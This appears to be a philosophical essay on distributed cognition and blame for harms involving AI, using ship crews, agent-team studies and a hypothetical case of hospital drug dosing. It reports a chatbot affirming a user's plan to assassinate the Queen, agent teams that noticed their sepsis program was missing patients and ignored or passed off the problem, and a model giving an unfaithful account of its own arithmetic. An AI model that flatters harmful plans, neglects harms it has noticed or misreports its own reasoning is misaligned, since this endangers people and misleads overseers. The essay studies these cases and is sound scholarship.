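Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, extends the vocabulary of distributed cognition to delusions. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he was a trained assassin and described his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot affirmed his belief and assured him that the plan was viable. Osler argues that such a delusion can be spread across the person and the chatbot, because the chatbot is both a tool for thinking and a companion that seems to confirm what the person concludes.

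The case shows that the chatbot encouraged Chail, whether or not they shared the delusion. Hutchins's work suggests a more modest diagnosis than shared delusion. The chatbot was largely repeating what Chail had told it, so its agreement added little evidence for his beliefs, just as a second airspeed dial set from the same wrong card adds little evidence that the first is right.

Ships and cockpits are a good model for the people and documents around an AI system. In both, information passes through media that others can inspect, people can usually explain their own part, and many failures come from not putting the parts together. The comparison fits the AI model itself less well, because a plotter who checks a bearing has usually taken bearings himself, whereas nobody who checks a model's output has produced one the way the model does.

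### A team of AI agents

A team of AI agents is easier to study than a ship's crew in one respect, because researchers can save everything that passes between its members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used such records to investigate why a team of agents may act less safely than one agent running on the same model. In their basic team, a manager divided a programming task into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. The agents shared files but could not see each other's reasoning, and the coders could not message one another.

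One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. Srinivasan and colleagues tested it on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, and had set the targets so that no program could meet both. Catching 95 percent means treating at least 27 patients, which gives an average cost of at least:

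(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and catching more cases.

A single agent generally chose a safer option than a team did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

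Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. They had another AI model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. When an agent in a team did notice the harm, it was more likely to ignore the problem, leave it to another agent or argue that it didn't need fixing.

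This is unlike the navigation teams that Seifert and Hutchins watched, whose members seemed to take responsibility for any part of the job they could help with. The coders had overlapping knowledge, since they all ran on the same model and each could presumably have done any of the others' jobs. They also had access to the files and could run the finished program. Of the four conditions for detecting an error, they mostly lacked attention to the whole, because their instructions directed each of them to one part of it.

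Across the five models, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for testing, noticing and attempting a fix, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap. In a second task, agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation while attracting views. The same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap in that task, and the result was not statistically significant.

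The 84 percent also needs care because the researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed whether agents tested the program. Teams that tested may have differed in other ways that made their programs safer.

They then tried several ways of organising the team. The table gives the average safety gain over the basic team for some of these. The gain is the increase in the share of cases caught for sepsis, and the reduction in the share of misinformation among recommended articles for the recommender.

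| Arrangement | Sepsis, percentage points | Recommender, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the finished program's safety and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the task, and it set out what the whole program had to achieve. The document did not make agents test more, but Srinivasan and colleagues think it made them write their own parts more cautiously, which would explain why it worked well alongside a safety lead.

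Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder it was responsible for the whole program. The safety lead resembles the evaluator who checks the work on some Navy ships, but the lead could also fix the problems it found. The weak results for group chat resemble those in Hutchins's simulations, but the simulated groups talked themselves into a shared mistake, whereas many of the agent teams never tested the finished program.

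A similar pattern appeared when agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than the single agent. Most other models showed smaller gaps between teams and single agents on this task. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models, and only tasks where a single agent's choice could serve as the standard.

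The comparison with ships works fairly well for the organisation of an agent team, where one can see who received which part of the task and what nobody checked. It works less well for the agents themselves. Nine people on a bridge are likely to make somewhat different mistakes, but nine copies of one model may share a blind spot that they would not find by checking each other's work.

### Inside a neural network

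Almost every step in a position fix produces something another person can see or hear. The steps also follow a known procedure, so someone who has done the job can check them. The recorder may make a mistake when he adds a relative bearing to the ship's heading, but everyone on the bridge knows what he was supposed to add.

A language model can add numbers too, but nobody gave it a procedure for doing so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their company, Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running side by side. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give the correct answer, 95, which is the number near 92 that ends in 5.

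When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the tracing showed that the model had used a different method. A model's visible reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reaches its answers.

The difference could matter to someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. Anyone who believed its explanation would expect trouble mainly in sums that involve carrying. But suppose the model adds 31 and 42, which involves no carrying, and its rough estimate comes out near 79 instead of 73. The last digit must be 3, and the nearest such number to 79 is 83, so the model might answer 83. (This is an invented error, not one that Lindsey and colleagues reported.)

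To trace a calculation, the researchers built a "replacement model", which imitates most of the original network using about 30 million units called features. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a sum ending in 5. The researchers followed the connections between features, then altered some features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as expected. For example, the model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. This is rather like changing a bearing in a ship's log and seeing the fix move on the chart.

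The researchers also found that the model uses its feature for adding 6 and 9 in places that do not look like arithmetic. The feature is active when the model predicts that volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Developers may have to discover the uses of such a feature one at a time, whereas a sailor knows when he is using a hoey.

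Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they had explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose the prompts, so the figure is not an estimate for all prompts, and the model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from 2024. But they worked at the company that made the model and had full access to its internals, and they still could not satisfactorily explain its answers to most of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

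Research in 2026 has made more of AI models' internal states visible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another copy to reconstruct the state from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured much of the state. The reconstructions recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the internal states. However, the descriptions also contained invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for instance, a description might include a king whom the passage never mentioned.

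The descriptions still helped researchers explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language. The mistake in those examples was easy to understand once the researchers had found them. So some of a trained model's failures do resemble those of a crew with a faulty compass, who lack one fact that would explain the problem.

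Other work suggests that only part of what happens inside a model can be described this way. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identified internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the model can report these representations and use them in deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing remains automatic and inaccessible. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these representations in a band of the network's intermediate layers.

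Researchers are also making the tracing faster. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do the slow work of grouping related features. On questions like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate step, such as Texas, for 97 of 100 prompts. Most other prompts have no known intermediate step to look for. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a network's calculations about as compactly with some of its own neurons as with specially trained features, so they may not always need a replacement model.

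Researchers can also train networks that are easier for people to read. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes small networks in which the mechanism behind a behaviour is simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. But such networks are extremely expensive to train and run, and the researchers doubt that anyone will use the method directly to build the most capable models.

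The unplanned way the Palau's plotter and recorder came to share the arithmetic is the closest thing on a ship to a learned procedure. Training a neural network also produces a working arrangement that nobody designed. But the Navy already knew how to do the sum the two men were dividing up, so Hutchins could compare their arrangement with it. Researchers studying a network have to work out what its quantities represent before they can ask whether it has combined them sensibly.

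Together, the ship's crew understood enough to explain an ordinary fix. The makers of a trained model probably cannot yet explain many of its outputs, even by pooling what they know. Better tools may change this, since the makers can in principle inspect every part of the network. However, Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a faithful account of the model's mechanisms would need an overwhelmingly large diagram. Even if researchers one day have a complete explanation of an answer, it might be too long for any one of them to grasp.

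### Knowing the limits without the inner workings

A reasonable reply is that people can use a system responsibly without knowing how it works inside, provided they know where it is reliable and what its mistakes could do. Navigators have long treated the magnetic compass this way. A crew can make a deviation table by turning the ship through a series of headings and comparing the compass with a known direction, without knowing which piece of iron is causing the error.

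The AI team studies give this reply some support. Srinivasan's safety leads helped on the sepsis task largely because they made it more likely that somebody would run the program on patient records, see that it was missing cases and try to fix it. Even if the program used another language model as a component, agents could count the missed patients without explaining how that model worked. Lindley and colleagues likewise say that nobody in a human-AI team needs a complete picture of the work. People do need to know what an agent can do and what somebody has to verify, which is close to what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires of the people who oversee high-risk systems.

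But a compass is much easier to test than a language model. Its deviation changes gradually as the ship turns, so the crew can measure it on a few dozen headings and estimate it for the headings in between. The questions people might ask a model can't be arranged on a similar scale, and a test can miss the case that matters. The program that told huskies from wolves by the snow would pass any test in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, were pictured in snow.

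Some knowledge of a model's inner workings can therefore help people decide what to test. Anthropic's researchers found the faulty training examples through a description of the model's internal states. But such methods offer only modest reassurance when they find nothing. Lindsey and colleagues warn that theirs would very likely miss important safety problems.

What people know about a model's limits may also stop being accurate when they use the model in a new arrangement. The Mythos Preview team scored only about 3 points below the single agent on the recommender task, the smallest gap of the five models, but it had the largest gap on the sepsis task. The two scores measure different things, but a company that had tested only the recommender would have had little reason to expect a team of the same agents to miss so many more patients than one agent.

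## Can distributed understanding make anyone responsible for what an AI system does?

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI model that recommends drug doses. One of its evaluators finds that the model recommends a dangerous dose for 4 percent of patients with kidney disease and almost never for anyone else. At a typical hospital, where 5 percent of patients have kidney disease, the model would recommend about 20 dangerous doses for every 10,000 patients. Doctors working alone make about 50 such mistakes for every 10,000 patients, and their error rate is the same whether or not a patient has kidney disease. The company reasonably concludes that the model will make hospitals safer.

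One of the hospitals that buys the model has a large kidney clinic. Its planning manager knows that 30 percent of its 10,000 patients a year have kidney disease, but she uses the figure only to decide how many nurses to hire. Nobody multiplies the numbers:

10,000 × 0.30 × 0.04 = 120

Over the next year the model recommends dangerous doses for 120 patients, and the doctors follow its advice. Without the model, they would have harmed fewer than half as many.

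In the earlier invented case of the hospital waiting list, nobody expected any harm. Here the evaluator foresaw exactly what kind of harm the model would do and lacked only the number, but that number made the difference between a sensible purchase and a bad one.

### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic about blame might argue as follows:

1. Someone is to blame for a harm only if they understood what they were doing and what might follow.
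2. Only the whole system of people, records and software understood enough to foresee the 120 dangerous doses.
3. It makes no sense to blame the whole system.
4. So nobody is to blame.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to blame somebody has to reject one of them.

It is probably an overstatement to say that the whole system understood the danger. *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* (Heersmink, 2016) retells an example that the philosopher Luciano Floridi took from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. One person knows that either the car is in the garage or Jill has it, and another knows that it isn't in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but it follows from what they know between them. Logicians call this "distributed knowledge". In this sense, the company and the hospital knew about the 120 dangerous doses before anyone switched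 the model on, even though nobody had thought of the number and it appeared in no document. The system contained the information, but it is hard to see what in it understood the danger. If anything, this strengthens the sceptic's case, because it leaves one fewer candidate for responsibility.

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, proved a related result about groups of people and AI agents. They set four requirements for dividing responsibility among individual agents:

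- An agent bears responsibility only for what it helped to cause.
- It bears no more than it could have foreseen.
- For every type of outcome, at least one agent bears a substantial share.
- For every type of outcome, the shares add up to full responsibility.

No scheme can meet all four once the AI agents are autonomous enough and the people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. An AI agent's autonomy is measured by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of hers. If these are 80 percent and 90 percent, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The dosing model would score close to zero because the doctors approve nearly everything it recommends, so the theorem does not cover the hospital. The hospital still presents a puzzle about blame, but the puzzle comes from how people divided the facts among themselves and could have arisen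 with a much simpler machine.

The requirement that the shares of responsibility add up is also questionable. In Duff's example of a well-maintained car whose steering fails, perhaps nobody is to blame for the damage. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest spreading accountability over groups rather than concluding that no one is responsible. Courts do this when they hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that cannot be divided among them.

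The number of people involved doesn't by itself create a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had fallen asleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, was deciding how much responsibility each of them bore. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends that problem to AI agents, whose behaviour may depend on instructions from a developer, a user and other agents at once. Unlike in the ferry disaster, it is not yet clear that anyone in the hospital case failed at anything.

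A purely causal test is not enough to establish blame. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a decision-making mechanism has a responsibility gap when no agent is "counterfactually" responsible for the outcome, roughly meaning that no one could have prevented it by acting differently. The evaluator could have prevented the harm with a phone call, so there is no gap by this test. But John could also have prevented Mary's broken arm by leaving the treadmill button alone, and that does not make him blameworthy.

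### Blaming the system, or everyone in it

Giere held that only the people in a distributed cognitive system are agents. Heersmink partly disagrees, because he thinks a person and a tool can form a single agent. He counts Otto and his notebook as one agent because Otto wrote the entries, consults them automatically and uses them to carry out his own intentions. He doesn't count a large laboratory as an agent, because no central controller's intentions guide all of its work. The dosing system is more like the laboratory, because the evaluator wants to measure errors, the planning manager wants enough nurses and each doctor wants to treat a patient, but nobody has a plan for the whole system.

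*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes what a cognitive process consists of from who the agent is. In one example, a taxi driver has learned to navigate entirely through an AI-powered app and would be lost without it. She and the app form one extended agent rather than a group of cooperating agents. This extended agent counts as a moral agent only if it can choose freely, weigh moral reasons and act on its conclusions. A doctor who relied on the dosing model for every prescription might resemble the driver. But blaming the extended agent she formed with the model would mean blaming her, and she did not know about either the 4 percent or the 30.

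F. Allan Hanson, who thinks people and artefacts can be responsible together, points out that we sometimes punish such a combination by breaking it up, as when a court suspends a reckless driver's licence or a parent takes away a child's toy. Heersmink replies that only the driver or the child minds the separation. The hospital could also break up its combination by no longer using the model. That would protect future patients, but it would not show that the combination had deserved punishment.

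Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, is more open to giving the machine a share of responsibility. She proposes treating moral agency as a matter of degree, so that an artificial agent might have some of it without consciousness or emotions. Being better able to predict and influence an outcome would then be a reason for an agent to bear more responsibility, as it is for an adult dealing with a child. Strasser assumes that some machines qualify but doesn't argue for it. Even if they do, the dosing model would be a poor candidate, because nobody had given it the number of kidney patients the hospital treated or used it to predict its own failures.

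*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* raises a more basic objection, that holding something responsible is pointless if people's reactions cannot affect it. The chapter leaves open whether they might one day affect machines. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold either an AI agent itself or an associated party, such as its owner, accountable, partly because some agents may have no owner anyone can find. Holding the agent accountable may be useful when the alternative is to let the harm continue. The dosing model has a manufacturer and a buyer, so there is less reason to hold the software itself accountable.

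Floridi makes a bolder proposal. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers harms that arise from many actions, none of them wrong in itself. His procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the harmful result.
2. Find the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every one of those agents as fully and equally responsible by default.
4. Get the network to produce a better result.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

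The default resembles strict liability in law, where a person may have to pay for damage without being at fault. It can be overridden, for example if an agent shows they were not involved. Responsibility always belongs to the agents, never to the network as a separate thing, so Floridi does not dispute the claim that blaming a whole system makes no sense.

Two Dutch court rulings illustrate the default of holding everyone involved responsible, and its limits. The law allowed at most two cyclists to ride side by side. When a third joined a pair, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. The law also allowed at most three boats to moor side by side on a certain river. When a fourth tied up in 1931, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three would have had much more trouble moving.

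By default, then, the evaluator, the planning manager, the doctors and the people who bought and sold the model would all be fully responsible for the 120 dangerous doses. Floridi concedes that this may seem unfair. He answers that some responsibility is tragic, falling on people who could not have avoided the harm, and that in other cases everyone can know the rule beforehand and take care. The second answer works well for cyclists, who can see when a third rider pulls up, but the planning manager could know the rule and still not know that her staffing figure was connected to drug doses.

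Floridi's scheme might nevertheless have prevented the harm, because a company that expected to share full responsibility would have had a strong reason to ask its customers about their patients. The company might also have refused to sell to kidney clinics at all, and Floridi accepts that his scheme may make people too cautious. Although he calls the agents blameable, he says the scheme's purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish people for bad results. A sceptic about blame could agree with most of this. Distributed cognition helps with the second step, tracing who and what produced the result, but it does not justify then holding every agent fully responsible by default.

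### Blaming the organisation

A hospital, unlike a loose network, has a board that can examine evidence, form a view on the hospital's behalf, act on it and revise it when someone objects. Philosophers who think organisations can be to blame usually look for a procedure of this kind. Distributed cognition does not require one. For example, the order of a shop queue is a good record of who arrived first, but the customers have no joint view and no procedure for forming or revising one.

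An organisation's view can also differ from the view of most of its members. Suppose a three-person committee must approve the dosing model if it is accurate enough and doctors would catch its remaining errors:

| Member | Accurate enough? | Would doctors catch the errors? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

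If the committee votes on each question and draws its conclusion from the results, it approves the model, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Beth and Carla can each say they were against it. It is then natural to criticise the hospital, since the approval came from its procedure rather than from what most committee members thought. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses research on this puzzle, known as the discursive dilemma, and on when it leaves a responsibility gap.

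However, a voting procedure cannot solve one difficulty in the dosing case. The board never considered kidney patients, so it had no view about them, and the two figures belonged to different organisations. One can criticise the hospital for not asking for failure rates by type of patient, and the company for not asking who its customers' patients were. Neither criticism requires that either organisation knew about the 120 dangerous doses.

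If the hospital had built the model itself, both figures would have been inside one organisation, and some American courts would have been willing to treat the hospital as knowing both. The best-known ruling is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), from the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. A customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing one teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. The law required the bank to report cash transactions above $10,000, but it did not report these withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and another a third, "the bank knows them all".

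The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and cannot plead innocence because no one employee had all of it. But the prosecution also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, either through an employee or through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. Some of the staff also apparently knew enough by themselves. A former teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The case therefore gives little support to the idea that innocent people's knowledge can add up to an organisation's guilt.

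The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected that idea in a 2010 case about false claims for government money. It objected to proving guilty knowledge by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", according to Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010). FindLaw's *US v. Science Apps. Int'l. Corp., No. 09-5385* (2010) says the statute was meant to catch false or fraudulent claims, not accidental or even negligent breaches of contract. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that courts have also generally refused to let pooled knowledge alone prove a company's intent.

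Connor Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, suggests a better use for pooled knowledge than showing that a company has a mind. It can show that the company had the information it needed to obey the law, but that its managers had built an inadequate system for using it. Elliott borrows the example of a thermostat, which discards the exact temperature and registers only "too hot" or "too cold". Every organisation also has to discard information, and the question is whether it discarded something it needed. If the company told hospitals only that the model fails for 0.2 percent of patients, the figure would be right for a typical hospital (5 percent of 4 percent) but would hide the one fact the kidney clinic needed.

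This would also protect an organisation from blame for an innocent slip. Elliott imagines a tax firm that files a false return because the one employee who knew about the false information was off sick. The firm could defend itself by showing that the failure went against its policies and usual practice. By the same reasoning, the hospital would have a defence if it always asked for failure rates by type of patient and the company's answer had been lost in the post. Testing such a defence requires tracing how information normally moves through the organisation, as Hutchins did on the bridge. The tracing provides evidence of whether the organisation built or tolerated an inadequate system, which is what would put it at fault.

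### Sharing responsibility for a joint activity

If four friends carrying a piano downstairs drop it on a neighbour, all four may share responsibility for the injury, even though nobody intended it. Each knew which corner he held and that the others held the rest, and they should have agreed who would watch the stairs.

The people in the dosing case are harder to see as a group. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, list the usual conditions for collective responsibility. All the members must know they belong to the group, identify with it, intend to bring about the outcome as that group, and contribute. Everyone in the dosing case contributed, but the evaluator may never have heard of the hospital, and the planning manager may not have known that it had bought a model. Lyreskog and colleagues think complex systems of people and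 AI may often fail these conditions, although it also seems wrong to blame individuals or to blame nobody.

A looser condition would require each person to know their own part and to know that others know the rest. The airline crew that Hutchins and Klausen recorded clearly met this condition, since the captain knew whom to ask when he missed part of a radio message. Such recordings are direct evidence of what colleagues expected of one another. In the dosing case, the evaluator surely realised that hospitals know their own patients, and the hospital's buyers surely realised that the company had test results, so each side had some reason to ask the other.

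But knowing that someone else has the missing facts can also be a reason not to ask for them. Pilots, for example, don't call the mechanics before every flight. The evaluator could reasonably have expected the hospital to work out the risk to its own patients, while the buyers could have expected the company to warn them if kidney clinics were a problem. Each relied on the other to do the multiplication, but neither had agreed to do it.

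The company and the hospital may still share the fault of never settling who would do it. Heersmink describes engineers who discuss whether to release an air-control system with a known bug. If they release it and someone is hurt, the whole group can share the responsibility, because they all knew about the danger. The company and the hospital had much less in common, so their shared fault is smaller.

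Responsibility is also hard to divide. Strasser doubts that it can be sliced like a pizza. It would make no sense to hold the evaluator responsible for 60 of the dangerous doses and the planning manager for the other 60, because each dose depended on both the flaw in the model and the hospital's decision to use it.

Lyreskog and colleagues prefer to focus on forward-looking responsibility, meaning what people in the system owe each other from now on. For instance, the company and the hospital could agree to compare failure rates with patient numbers every month. That would be a good agreement, but one of the 120 patients could still fairly ask who was responsible for what happened last year.

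### Answering for how the knowledge was arranged

The sceptic's first premise requires actual understanding. This is stricter than the usual epistemic condition for responsibility, which a person can also meet if they should have known. So one can look for someone who could have obtained both figures, whose job was to do so, and who would then have seen the danger.

The evaluator and the planning manager do not fit this description well. The evaluator measured the failure rate correctly and reported it to her superiors. The manager had no reason to send her staffing figures to a software company. The fault more likely lies with the people who approved the purchase at the hospital and those who decided what the company would tell its customers. Perhaps none of them had seen either figure, but a buyer of a medical product ought to ask which patients it fails and how many of them the hospital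 has. The people whose job was to bring this knowledge together may therefore be more to blame than those who held it, even if they had none of it themselves.

Such a duty can fairly cover only combinations of facts that a careful person would think of beforehand. If a hospital's staff know 1,000 separate facts, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and almost all of them are harmless. The dangerous pair looks obvious after an accident because the investigator already knows which two facts to combine. The duty probably covers the kidney figures, because doctors already adjust the doses of many drugs for patients with kidney disease.

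There is also a good deal of evidence that groups are bad at combining what their members separately know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which everyone knows the facts that favour a wrong answer, and each person also holds a fact that no one else has and that is needed for the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups talked much more about facts they all knew than about facts only one member knew, and were much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

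Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave such tasks to people and to language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, a group of four must choose where to go in an emergency. One member knows that the river is just below the level of the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out crossing the bridge, but together they do, much as the 4 percent and the 30 percent together ruled out buying the model.

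| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right when given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped, but both kinds of group still did much worse than individuals who had all the facts. On a larger set of 65 tasks, groups of agents built on 15 different models were right 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. The agents could generally use a fact once one of them mentioned it. They failed mainly because they did not ask what facts the others might have.

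The gap between 30.1 and 80.7 percent depends partly on how Li and colleagues chose the 65 tasks. Most came from a set of 200 that GPT-4.1 had written, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually got right with all the facts and usually got wrong without them. The models they tested are also no longer the best available. The human result is harder to discount because it agrees with decades of earlier research.

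These findings make it easier to blame whoever organised a group for what it missed, and harder to blame ordinary members, since people who don't know that a fact is missing rarely think to ask for it. Li and colleagues found that a simple structured procedure for communicating substantially improved the agents' results. So a manager who puts the right people in one room and hopes that the facts will come out has not done enough, at least if she could easily have told each of them to share what only they knew.

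The doctors had a duty too. Babushkina argues in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* that a person who decides with an AI system's help must examine her reasons for believing its output and not rely only on a high reported success rate, since that rate may hold only for cases like those in the tests. She adds that people can be to blame for letting their own knowledge decline, because they usually remain free to find things out. An example would be a kidney specialist who stopped noticing obviously excessive doses after a year of accepting recommendations. But if the doses looked normal and the failure rate was in a confidential report, she could have found out little.

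This answer to the sceptic uses distributed cognition more than the others do. To decide whether the buyers should have known the number, we have to find out who had each figure, in what form, and how much effort it would have taken to bring them together. Those findings are evidence for a charge of negligence, but the charge also requires a duty, and a description of how information moved cannot show that anyone had one.

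### Accepting responsibility with the post

The hospital could also name one person, such as its chief executive, to answer for everything the model does. Floridi remarks that we already blame presidents, generals and company directors for their subordinates' mistakes, even mistakes they knew nothing about, because we lack a better way of allocating responsibility. After Apple launched its maps app in 2012 with unmapped roads and wrongly labelled places, it removed the senior executive in charge of the software. Heersmink thinks this made sense, since the executive was ultimately responsible for the product.

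A mathematical result may make the arrangement more attractive. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees showed that a group that decides the way the purchasing committee did can avoid both gaps in responsibility and its "fragmentation" only if a single member determines every decision. They call this a dictatorship. Navies seem to have reached a similar conclusion about ships. But if a chief executive signs whatever the committee recommends, the committee still determines the result. She is not a dictator in this sense, and giving her the title would not remove the gap.

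As with a ship's captain, accepting the chief executive's post gives the patients someone to question but cannot make a blameless person blameworthy. It can create duties, though, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that anyone who has a duty becomes a candidate for blame if she neglects it. If the chief executive's duties include making sure that somebody compares the company's test results with the hospital's patients, and she never appointed anybody, she is at fault for that, whether or not she knows what the model does to kidney patients or how to work out a percentage.

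The chief executive must answer for the harm however knowledge was distributed, so distributed cognition can only help her explain it, though a patient may well want that explanation. If she explained who had which figure, the patient would learn how the hospital came to harm her, and the next chief executive would learn what to change.

### If the facts had been different

Three changes to the case show how much depends on what people could have found out:

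- The company runs a website where any hospital can enter its patient numbers and see the failures to expect. Nobody at the hospital uses it.
- The hospital has a safety officer whose written duties include comparing a model's known failures with the hospital's patients. She doesn't do it.
- The model fails only for kidney patients whose blood results come from one laboratory's software. It learned this quirk in training, and no reasonable test would have revealed it.

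| Who might be responsible | Unused website | Negligent safety officer | Fault nobody knew about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system | Still not an agent | Still not an agent | Still not an agent |
| The hospital | At fault if it never told its staff to use the website | At fault if it gave her too little time or access | Not at fault |
| Everyone in the joint activity | A stronger case, if they knew where to look | A weaker case, since others could leave it to her | No case |
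| Whoever should have joined the facts | The buyers, if they knew about the website | The safety officer | Nobody |
| The chief executive, by her post | Must answer | Must answer | Must answer |

The website makes the buyers more like John in the version of his story where he throws away the operating booklet. They could have learned of the danger in a few minutes, and the company had told them so. If the company had mentioned the website only on page 90 of the contract, the buyers would have a better excuse and the company would have a worse one. An available source of information makes people responsible only if they knew about it and had some reason to use it.

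The safety officer is the clearest candidate for blame because she could have asked for the failure rate, had a duty to ask, and could have done the calculation in seconds. Even Zimmerman's strict view of ignorance might not excuse her, since written duties make it more likely that she knew what she was neglecting. But if the hospital had given her 40 models to check in a week, much of the blame would move to whoever set the workload. And if she had asked, and the company had given her only its overall figure of 0.2 percent, she would have expected 20 dangerous doses, and the person to question would be whoever at the company chose to leave out the 4 percent figure.

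When nobody knew about the fault, pooling everyone's knowledge would not have revealed it. An investigator who reconstructs what each person knew can then clear them, which is as useful as finding a culprit. The sceptic is right about blame here, but because nobody understood the fault, not because understanding was spread over many people. The patients could still receive compensation and an explanation. If the company had cancelled a round of testing to meet a launch date, and that testing would have exposed the fault, whoever made that decision could be to blame for it, even if they had never heard of the laboratory's software.
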